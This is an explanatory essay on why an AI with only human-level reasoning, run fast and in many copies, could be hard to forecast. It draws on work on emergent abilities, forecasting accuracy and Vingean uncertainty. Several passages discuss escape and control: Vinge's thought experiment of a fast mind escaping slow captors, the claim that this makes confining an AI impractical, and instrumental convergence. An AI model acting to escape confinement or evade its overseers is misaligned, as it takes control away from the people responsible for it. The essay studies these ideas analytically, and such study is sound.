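# Why a fast, numerous AI with ordinary human-level thinking could be hard to anticipate

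## Human-level thinking, but far more of it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system could outperform people in two ways. It could think better than people do and reach ideas that no human mind would reach. Or it could think roughly as well as a capable person, but much faster, at much lower cost and in many copies at once. The second kind of system seems tamer, and its abilities seem easier to foresee because people already know a good deal about what human thinking can do.

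Such a system could surprise people even if a person could have had each of its thoughts, because what is true of each thought may not be true of all of them together. A literate adult could read any book in a national library but not every book in it, and it is hard to say what someone who had read them all would notice. Likewise, it is an open question what a very large number of humanly possible thoughts, each building on others, would add up to.

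### Terms and an example

Much of the argument turns on the difference between what an AI does to society and how it thinks. The term "transformative AI" is about the effect on society. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. He added a more detailed test, which an AI can meet in any of three ways:

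- by being able to do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
- by being able to do the work behind most full-time jobs as they stood in 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of human workers; or
- by driving such a transition directly, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

None of this requires a mind better than a human one. Karnofsky allowed that an AI could be transformative while lacking many human abilities.

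Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions of the term in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, because it is unclear what would count as "comparable to" the industrial revolution. They still prefer the term to "human-level AI" because it includes systems that change society enormously without matching people in every area. They also set a high bar for the comparison: electricity transformed many parts of life, but in their view it did not by itself change the nature of civilisation as farming did.

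"Human-level thinking" is reasoning that a capable human expert could also have done, step for step, given the same information and enough time. A chain of reasoning that would take an expert four hundred years still counts as human-level if the expert could have taken each step. The term describes only the reasoning itself, so an AI that thinks only at the human level can still be transformative.

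Three more terms describe the quantity of thinking. An instance is one running copy of an AI system, with its own task and working memory. The speed ratio is the number of hours of expert work that one instance completes in an hour, so an instance with a speed ratio of 10 finishes in one hour a job that would take an expert ten. The ratio counts only finished work, so an instance that produces text very quickly but has to redo most of it has a low speed ratio. An expert-year, the unit of total labour, is the thinking that one human expert does in a year of work. Ten experts working for one year supply ten expert-years, as does one expert working for ten years.

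Total labour does not measure serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Three hundred translators can roughly translate a 300-page book in about the time one of them needs for a page, because no page has to wait for another. Three hundred mathematicians cannot divide a proof in the same way if each lemma depends on the one before. The proof has far greater serial depth, though both jobs may need the same number of expert-hours.

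One example is an AI system that runs 100,000 instances, each as able as a good human expert but 100 times as fast. Only its speed and the number of instances are superhuman.

### Better minds and faster minds

The earliest well-known account of machines that outstrip people was about better minds. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, causing an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

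Good treated speed and numbers only as engineering means of building a superior mind. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he expected computer components to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still judged it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would also need to be "ultraparallel", meaning that it would do a huge number of operations side by side. He did not ask what an ordinary mind could do with the same advantages.

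The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used the name "weak superhumanity" in *Technological Singularity* for a mind that thinks like a human but much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours in more than speed. He argued for taking the weak kind seriously with a thought experiment in which you are locked in a house and have only limited contact with captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that you would find a way out over some years of your own time, each of which would last about 32 seconds for the captors.

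The prisoner in this story needs no idea that his captors could not have had. He has years to look for a weakness, while they have minutes to notice that he is looking. The story is not evidence, and it assumes that a way out exists for someone who thinks long enough. Vinge's ratio is also ten thousand times that of the example system. But the story shows how a person could accept that a system thinks only ordinary thoughts and still have reason to worry about what those thoughts will produce.

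Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, even run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight. He thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future, which he expected to defy all extrapolation. Weak superhumanity mattered to him mainly because it was enough to make confining an AI impractical.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of these arguments, separated the two ideas more carefully. An intelligence explosion is Good's process, in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor. A speed explosion needs only faster successors. Suppose that processor speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that AI systems of human level take over the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months,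 and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

On these assumptions, speed passes every finite limit within four years, even though no designer in the series is cleverer than the first. Chalmers pointed out that physics would stop the process well short of infinity, but he also thought human thinking was unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit. He concluded that the two explosions are logically independent, so either could happen without the other. In a footnote he mentioned that there could also be a "population explosion", or rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers, an idea he credited to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

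For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers assumed that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. This assumption is in tension with his proposal to measure intelligence by behaviour, which he made to set aside disputes about consciousness. A faster system behaves differently whenever there is a deadline. Given a week, it solves problems that a slower system of equal quality leaves unsolved. A behavioural test can cleanly separate speed from intelligence only if it gives every system as much time as it needs, and real tasks seldom allow that.

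The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, turned these possibilities into a classification that many later writers use. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the relevant chapter for a reading group, sets out its three forms:

| Form | What it is | Where it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Speed superintelligence | A mind that does what a human mind does, but much faster | Work that one person could do, given far longer |
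| Collective superintelligence | Many smaller intellects working together | Work that divides into parts |
| Quality superintelligence | A mind at least as fast as a human one and much better in the quality of its thinking | Work that people cannot do in practice |

The example system has advantages in speed and numbers but not in quality. Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. The *Superintelligence 5* guide illustrates this with a search for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do anything that a comparable group can. It considers the objection that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, and answers that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times. This is reasonable,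 but it assumes the mind is flexible enough to think in several ways.

Bostrom also held that the three forms have different "direct reach" but the same "indirect reach", meaning that they are good at different tasks but any of them could eventually create the others. If the example system spent its labour on AI research and built a better mind than its own, that mind might well surprise people, but the surprise would no longer come from human-level thinking alone. The effect of quantity by itself lies in what the system can do without building such a mind, or before it does.

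### A yardstick from Google DeepMind

Bostrom's categories describe kinds of advantage but not their size. In June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind proposed something closer to a measurement in *From AGI to ASI*. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system about as intelligent as a single human, meaning the median person's level on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks.

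They say an ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also need much less time, perhaps a tenth as much or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group with no limit on its tools could first build an ASI and then give it the problem. In the units defined above, the human effort comes to between a hundred thousand and a million expert-years.

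This bar concerns results. Genewein and colleagues say that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, and they set the bar high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives. Their definition doesn't require any one instance to have a thought beyond human reach.

A single instance of the example system is already above their AGI, since it works like a good expert and not like a median person. They place a system between AGI and ASI if it performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad range of tasks. Whether all 100,000 instances together would qualify as ASI is harder to say. It depends on how well they coordinate, and on how many important problems require long sequences of steps or physical experiments that extra labour cannot get around. Chalmers, by contrast, reserves "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent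 human. If speed does not count as intelligence, a single instance would never qualify, however fast it ran. Much disagreement about whether a system is "superintelligent" may come down to whether people judge the quality of a mind or what it gets done by a given date.

### Real systems are uneven

The main doubt about this argument is its premise, since no existing AI system is an ordinary human-level thinker that happens to be fast. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI, so the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start. They expect the abilities of real systems to be "jagged" compared with people's. Today's language models, for example, can take in several books in seconds, which no human expert can do.

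The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go much further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", which is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and can mix remarkable insight with errors few people would make even within one domain. They call "human-level intelligence" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people revise it whenever a machine meets it, as happened with chess. It is vague because an overall score would require listing every type of cognitive task and giving each a weight, and equally plausible sets of weights could produce very different scores. It is arguably unprincipled because it elevates the particular strengths of one species.

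If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, there is no single scale of intelligence on which a machine rises past the human level. Genewein and colleagues do rely on such a scale, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler ones more weight. They stress that they do not use the score literally. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would presumably answer that weighting by simplicity is one choice among many, and that seems a fair criticism of any claim to rank whole minds.

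It is less of a problem for the definition of human-level thinking given earlier, which applies to particular pieces of reasoning and does not rank minds. Under that definition, a piece of reasoning is human-level if a capable expert could also have done it, step for step, and we can often judge this without deciding how to weigh chess against eyesight. The definition is still somewhat vague, since experts differ and a step that is obvious to one may be beyond another. But words like "competent" are vague in the same way, and people manage to use them in examinations and courtrooms.

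The example system is deliberately idealised to isolate the effect of the amount of thinking, as a controlled experiment isolates one factor. When a real AI system does something that nobody foresaw, the cause might be a superhuman ability to spot some kind of pattern, or it might be the amount of thinking that went into the work, and the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The example system is defined to have no such ability. If it would still be hard to anticipate, then the amount of thinking is enough to make an AI hard to anticipate, and the argument does not depend on machines ever having ideas beyond human reach.

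Even this system would not be wholly familiar by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's criteria. They include processing speed, and how serial or parallel the processing is, among the things that make an intelligence resemble ours. A collection of 100,000 fast experts is somewhat strange in those respects, although a person could follow any one of its thoughts.

The idealisation leaves out any superhuman strengths a real system might have, as well as its weaknesses. Superhuman strengths would give the system more ways to surprise people, so leaving them out understates the problem, while leaving out the weaknesses overstates what the system could do. Copying could make those weaknesses worse than they would be in a human workforce. A hundred thousand human experts make different mistakes and catch some of one another's, but the same number of copies of one AI system may all share a blind spot, and then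 no amount of checking by further copies can be relied on to find it.

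## What makes a capability expected or unexpected

Whether the example system would be hard to anticipate depends on what counts as anticipating it. "AI will change medicine" is too vague to count, because it would be true in almost any future. A useful forecast specifies an ability, roughly how good AI will be at it, and a date.

A capability is expected if, before the system ran, informed forecasters gave it a substantial chance of appearing at about the level and date it did. It is unexpected if they had not considered it, or had thought it unlikely at that level or date. Both terms depend on what forecasters believe as well as what the system can do, so a capability can stop being unexpected without any change in the system.

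The threshold for a "substantial" probability is a matter of choice. One chance in five seems reasonable, since most people would prepare for a serious danger at those odds, and little here depends on the exact figure. It matters more that good forecasters are sometimes surprised. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of ten events, about one should happen. A single surprise is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting, but a long run of surprises in the same direction is strong evidence.

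### Kind, level, date and combination

Forecasters can miss a kind of ability altogether. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues reported with surprise that language models could work as simple recommendation systems with minimal effort and hardly any training data for the purpose. They warned that even a model's developers may not know most of what it can do, because an ability can stay hidden until someone gives the model an input that calls for it.

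A forecast can also be right about the kind of ability but wrong about its level, as when people expect a model to be passable at arithmetic and it turns out to be excellent. Or it can be right about both and wrong about the date. Getting the date wrong is often the least serious error, because people who were preparing for an ability in 2030 will at least have started if it arrives in 2027, unlike people who never considered it.

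Forecasters may know every ability a system has and still fail to predict what it can do by combining them. Finding a flaw in a program, confirming that it is real and writing a repair are three familiar skills. Genewein and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which AI did all three for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Flaws of this type let an ordinary user gain control of a machine. A forecaster who knew that AI had each skill might not have predicted this result.

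Combinations of abilities are hard to foresee partly because there are so many. A list of 50 abilities contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Most of these are uninteresting, but nobody checks them all to find the exceptions.

### Foreseen and foreseeable

Saying that nobody could have foreseen an ability is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody did, because it concerns what the evidence of the time would have supported rather than what people wrote down. We can test the stronger claim by asking whether a capable team, with all the evidence available beforehand and plenty of time to study it, would have given the ability substantial probability. If so, the ability was foreseeable, even if nobody predicted it.

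This test is easy to abuse, because anyone who knows the answer can find a clue that pointed to it. One safeguard is to ask what else the same reasoning would have predicted. Reasoning that predicted one real ability and ten that never appeared would not have been much help.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, drew a reasonable conclusion that turned out to be wrong. Even their largest version did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed building a different type of model. Google later got above-chance results from a much larger model, PaLM, without the major design changes they had suggested. The GPT-3 team did not foresee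 this, and it is unclear whether they could have, because a series of chance-level results is consistent both with a model that needs to be bigger and with one that will never learn the task.

Whether an ability is expected also depends on whose expectations count. This report uses those of informed forecasters, meaning people who follow the field closely, have seen the public test results and stated their probabilities in advance. The general public is a poor standard because specialists already know much of what surprises it. The best single forecaster is no better, since among many thousands of published predictions somebody will have predicted almost anything. A correct forecast in a book that no decision-maker read shows that an ability was foreseeable, but it does not make the ability expected. The staff of the company that builds a system may know things that nobody outside can learn,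 so an ability can be expected inside the company and unexpected by this standard, which would be a reason for the company to publish more.

Informed forecasters can also predict a system's abilities correctly but misjudge what happens once it is released. A person might predict its score on every test without considering what happens when a hundred million people start using it, or how governments will react. Forecasters can often correct such mistakes by thinking through the consequences of their forecasts more carefully.

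### Sorting the example system's abilities

Some of the example system's abilities are expected because anyone who has read its specification can work them out by arithmetic. For example, an instance running at 100 times an expert's speed finishes a 40-hour week of expert work in 24 minutes.

| What the system does | How far people could expect it |
|---|---|
| One instance does an expert's working week in 24 minutes | Fully: it follows from the speed ratio |
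| 100,000 instances each audit a different company, a 400-hour job, in four hours | Fully, provided that the audits are independent and the records are available |
| The system solves research problems that have been open for decades | In kind, but not which problems, how many or when |
| Someone combines its findings from distant fields for a purpose that nobody had considered | Hardly at all, except that something of this sort may happen |

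The top of the table describes one piece of work, and the bottom describes all of the work together. One instance does a week of expert work in 24 minutes. In that time, the whole system does 100,000 such weeks, or about 2,000 expert-years. It could work on every open question in a field at once, then use the answers to start another round. A forecaster could know exactly what one week of expert work looks like and still not know what the whole system would produce.

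Human researchers regularly find things that nobody predicted, with ordinary minds working at ordinary speed. A vast increase in the amount of research would be an odd reason to become more confident about what it will find. The results might still be unsurprising if many instances repeat one another's work or all get stuck for lack of the same experiment.

### The debate about emergent abilities

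Language models are a well-documented case in which people increased model size and training computation and tried to predict which abilities would follow. This evidence bears on the argument indirectly, because a larger model is usually better at each step of its work, while each instance of the example system stays as good as it was and only the amount of work grows. It can still show whether steadily increasing some quantity can produce abilities that people fail to predict.

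Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that a model's particular abilities are harder to predict than its loss, which measures its error in predicting text. Loss falls so regularly as developers add data, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that they can estimate it before training. Accuracy on a specific task can change much less evenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, but accuracy was 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season.

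Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected many examples, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. In each, performance stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model passes only if it gets them all right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it passes with probability *p*²⁰.

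| Accuracy on each step | Average number of correct steps out of 20 | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 0.004% |
| 70% | 14 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Accuracy per step and the number of correct steps both rise steadily down the table, but success on the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. Small tests exaggerate this effect. A model with 70% accuracy per step would complete about 8 in 10,000 such tasks, but it would very probably score zero on a test of 100.

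Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real results. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), performance rose smoothly with model size. Larger tests showed that even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. They also produced "emergent" abilities on purpose, in image-processing networks where nobody had reported any, by choosing a measure that changes abruptly.

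This explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make them unimportant. A program with one wrong step in twenty may not run at all, and a single false step invalidates a proof, so all-or-nothing scoring measures what people need from this kind of work. The lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues is that someone who measures accuracy on the separate steps, and knows how many there are, may be able to predict a jump in finished tasks. If forecasters didn't take those measurements, the ability was unexpected even though it was foreseeable.

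Such predictions are delicate, because small differences in accuracy compound. On the 20-step task, a model with 95% accuracy per step succeeds 36% of the time and one with 97% succeeds 54% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same formula round to find the longest task that a model can finish half the time:

number of steps = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

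An AI that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up on a short test, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

Real models do not keep the same accuracy throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as words came in. The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best was completing the task less than half the time. One cause was that a model became more likely to make mistakes once the record contained its own earlier ones. Models that do reason in writing first did not have this weakness, and one of them,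 GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. A forecast based on the first step alone would have rated both types of model about the same.

### What later research adds

Research since 2023 supports part of each position. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) scored two sets of multiple-choice tests with measures that give partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve abruptly once the model's loss fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, though only for small models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported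 jumps but not all, and that researchers don't yet know which ones reflect real changes inside a model.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also object to scoring arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one digit is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. They are right that smooth improvement on such a measure is weak evidence of whether a model can add. But Schaeffer and colleagues need to show only that something measurable was improving before the answers became correct.

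In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) explain much of the disagreement. Training starts from random values, and most studies train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on simple tasks such as addition, changing only the random start. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that also worked on longer problems and those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure. A similar split appeared when they retrained part of a real language model 80 times, with different random starts, and tested it on multiple-choice questions.

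Two teams could train the same design on the same data and get models with different abilities, and neither team could have learned from the design which abilities its model would have. The best forecast for a single model may therefore be a probability. The share of training runs that produce a given ability can still be predictable, but very few organisations can afford to train a large model hundreds of times, so that share may be unknown.

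A change can also be both abrupt and predictable. Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues review, mixed a small set of fact-filled biographies into a large body of web text. The models learned almost none of the facts, even after thousands of exposures, unless the biographies exceeded a certain proportion of the mix. That threshold depended on the size of the model according to a simple formula.

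Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would set most of this evidence aside. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, they argue that a curve of test scores, whether smooth or abrupt, cannot show that an ability is emergent in the sense used in physics and biology. To show that, researchers would have to find a mechanism inside the model that explains the behaviour in simpler terms than the individual parameters do. That may be the right standard for a science of emergence, but it is stricter than forecasters need, because an ability that catches people unprepared has the same consequences whether or not it meets this definition.

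### How forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict AI scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. That is more than double the forecast, but it is only 5 problems out of 15. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least 5 out of 15 about one time in twenty, so the result could be luck, though that is unlikely.

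*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, made the opposite error. When the team graded its predictions, it judged that progress had run at about 65% of the expected pace, and it later raised the figure to about 75%. Something predicted to be two years away would arrive about 13 months late at 65% of the expected pace, and about 8 months late at 75%. The team was grading its own work, and combining very different predictions into one figure requires judgement about how to weigh them. Still, the error is modest for a forecast of this type, which many readers had found extreme.

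These misses are about how capable AI would be and when. Surveys can be scored only on the questions somebody thought to ask, and scenarios are easiest to grade on the events they include. Neither record measures how often AI systems acquire abilities nobody had listed, so accurate forecasts on benchmark questions would not show that such surprises are rare.

Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), a newsletter essay, argues that people systematically make the mistake of expecting AI to improve at what it already does, such as coding, but to stay bad at everything else. The essay points out that many of today's most impressive abilities lie in areas where AI was nearly useless five years ago. In 2021, for instance, AI was unreliable at arithmetic, and it is now settling old mathematical conjectures, though mostly by finding counterexamples. The essay offers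 no survey of what people expect, so the mistake may be less common than it suggests. Its advice is still sound. If new kinds of ability have appeared every few years, the simplest extrapolation is that more will appear. The essay concedes that their order of arrival is hard to predict.

Some narrower forecasts have been quite accurate. Berti and colleagues describe a method that predicts a model's test results from its expected loss, with errors of about 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Another method retrains small models on a particular task to estimate when larger ones will learn it unaided, but it works only for models that use up to about four times as much computation. A third predicted results on BIG-Bench very well when its data included similar models and tasks, and less well for new combinations of the two. All of these methods work best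 for cases similar to the data they are based on. The example system would do thousands of expert-years of work every hour, which is very different from anything in the data forecasters have.

Long-range forecasts are also unreliable because small disagreements about growth rates compound. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines hardware with improvements in efficiency, grows about tenfold a year, but they stress that the true figure could be much higher or lower. If one forecaster assumes fivefold growth and another twentyfold, their estimates differ by a factor of about 1,000 after five years. They may also disagree about how much ability that compute would add.

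### Tests at small and large budgets

A test shows what a model did with a certain amount of computation, but people often read the result as a fixed limit on what the model can do. They can then be surprised, because the same model may do much better with more time to reason or more attempts. This cause of surprise is relatively easy to reduce.

The 20-step task shows why. A model with 70% accuracy per step completes the task 0.08% of the time, and most testers would record that it cannot do it. Suppose that the model makes *k* attempts, that each succeeds independently with probability *q*, and that someone can recognise a correct result. The chance of at least one success is

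1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

When *q* is 0.08%, the chance of at least one success is about 55% in a thousand attempts and about 98% in five thousand. The model has not improved between the failed test and the near-certain success. The example system could make five thousand attempts using one in twenty of its instances.

The formula gives an optimistic estimate. If a model always makes the same mistake at step 7, then *q* is zero and a million attempts achieve no more than one. If nobody can tell which of five thousand answers is correct, having a correct one among them helps little. But where attempts vary and correct answers are easy to recognise, a test with a small budget understates what a large budget will achieve. Experiments with larger budgets often do find better results.

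Developers can run the same test at several budgets to see whether performance is still rising at the largest one. They can also sample heavily from a model that seems to fail, to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from a rate of zero. Berti and colleagues describe a measure for this called PASSUNTIL, which repeats a task until the model succeeds. Its inventors used it to track progress too small for ordinary tests to detect. They had tried it only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, but the principle is the same for larger ones.

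Expensive tests also help forecast what will soon be cheap. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If only the richest laboratory can afford to demonstrate an ability now, many organisations should expect to have it before long.

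Larger testing budgets help mostly with surprises about how strong an ability is and when it appears. They help less with abilities that nobody has thought to test, since running an arithmetic test for longer won't show whether a language model can recommend films. The only complete test of what 100,000 fast instances do in a year is to let them work for a year, so it can't predict the result in advance. Testers can instead try 100 instances, then 1,000, then 10,000, and extrapolate, which will work as long as nothing new begins between the last test and the full system.

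## Predicting results without predicting steps

Even without a full-scale test, people can reason about what the example system would do, but how well depends on what they try to predict. They might try to predict its next action, such as which line of research it will take up tomorrow, or an outcome, such as whether it will find a treatment for a disease by the end of the year. They might also try to predict only the limits of what it could do, for instance that it will never build a perpetual motion machine. Someone can be very bad at predicting actions and still be quite good at predicting outcomes and limits.

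### Chess against a stronger player

Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Its programmers could not have known its moves in advance. Otherwise, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. But they knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to beat nearly anyone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this situation "Vingean uncertainty", after Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, defines the term as becoming less confident about a program's exact actions and more confident about their final result.

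You can be sure where a series of moves will lead without being sure of the moves. The article explains this with an imaginary second chess player, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If it has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you wrote down. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you would expect to do far better against RandomBlue.

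A surprising move should also change your expectations differently depending on which player makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your chances are worse than you believed. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a bad random pick, so you can expect to win sooner.

All this can happen with a mind no smarter than ours, although Arbital presents it as a feature of smarter ones. Suppose your opponent is your equal, except that she gets 100 minutes for each move and you get one. You should expect to lose most of the games, but you won't be able to predict her moves, because you don't have time to look as far ahead as she does. If she makes an odd move, you should worry. This is Vingean uncertainty, even though the players differ only in how much time they have. The article mentions a related case, in which an agent considers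 what will happen if it spends another minute thinking. The agent can't know beforehand what it will conclude, because then it wouldn't need the extra minute.

Outcomes are unusually easy to predict in chess because a game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and everyone knows which one each player wants. Elsewhere, if you know a system's aim, you can predict only the part of the probable outcome that the aim covers. If you know that an instance will cut a factory's costs, you still don't know whether it will redesign a valve or sack the night shift. The prediction also depends on one side being more capable than the other. If a bank uses the example system to look for weaknesses in its software, and a criminal gang has an equally good system doing the same, a slower observer has no reason to expect either side to win.

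In a very simple, closed domain, people can predict even the moves, because they may already know the best way to play. A faster player of noughts and crosses will still only draw against anyone who knows the game. People can also sometimes predict the means without knowing the end. Arbital's example is a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. If it contains superconducting cables, they are probably there to carry electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity is for. This is the idea behind "instrumental convergence", the claim that agents with very different goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals.

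### Vinge's wall and its critics

Vinge claimed much more than this. He once tried to write something like the story of the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge applied this writer's problem to the real future. He predicted that the arrival of greater-than-human minds would be a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to sense this point approaching, as an opaque wall across the future.

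Vinge argued by analogy. Natural selection can test a plan only by trying it out in the world. Humans can test plans in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster, which sets them far apart from other animals. He expected machines that ran such tests much faster still to create a similar gap between our past and our future.

This argument about speed fits awkwardly with his view that speed alone is a poor guide to what is coming. He wrote that without superhuman minds, we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. The analogy is also weaker for speed than it looks, because human thought differs from natural selection in kind as well as pace. Humans can try things out in a mental picture of the world, which evolution lacks.

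In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited comments on Vinge's idea, and he published responses from thirteen people, with Vinge's replies, as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Bostrom, one of the thirteen, pointed out that people used the word "singularity" for three claims: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that what follows is unpredictable. He was not at all sure that the third was true, even if the first two were. He noted that it is a strong claim because it means nobody can know anything about the later world. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to steer events, because they could not tell which present actions would help.

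Bostrom thought that physics, economics and goals would still support predictions. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several competed, economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour. Because people will build the first superintelligences, people can influence what they value. Very capable minds will then reshape the world to suit their values. Bostrom therefore suggested that the future might follow one of a fairly small number of paths, each leading to the state that best satisfies a particular value.

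The suggestion about tracks is the least secure of these. It depends on builders being able to give a system the values they intend, and Bostrom treated failure to do so as a serious mistake that they might well avoid. He also conceded that knowing a system's values may not tell us what the future looks like. Even if we knew that a superintelligence would create as much pleasure as possible, we might not be able to work out what physical structure it would build to do so.

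Michael Nielsen, another of the thirteen, called it ridiculous to claim that we can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. For him, predicting means giving some futures a higher probability than others, as people could before the American presidential election of 1996. He especially emphasized ruling things out. Special relativity gives us strong reason to think that nobody, however clever, will send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using facts known since the 1920s. A limit can go unnoticed for half a century until someone finds it by reasoning alone. A fast system might discover many more such limits, but people would then be learning them from the system they were trying to predict.

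Nielsen also looked to computer science, which has proofs that some problems have no efficient solution. The example system does ten million times as much work as one expert in the same time. If each extra unit of a problem's size doubles the work, the system can solve cases only 23 units larger than the expert can, even if the work divides perfectly, because ten million is only a little more than 2²³. We can therefore know before anyone switches the system on that its enormous advantage in quantity will achieve very little on problems like this.

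Max More, also in the collection, specifically considered fast minds of human quality. He thought a few of them would make little difference, and that millions working together would bring impressively swift improvements but no radical break, because they would still have to wait for experiments and for slower people. He may be right about the world as a whole, but a swift improvement can still surprise a forecaster if it brings a drug or a weapon that she thought was thirty years away.

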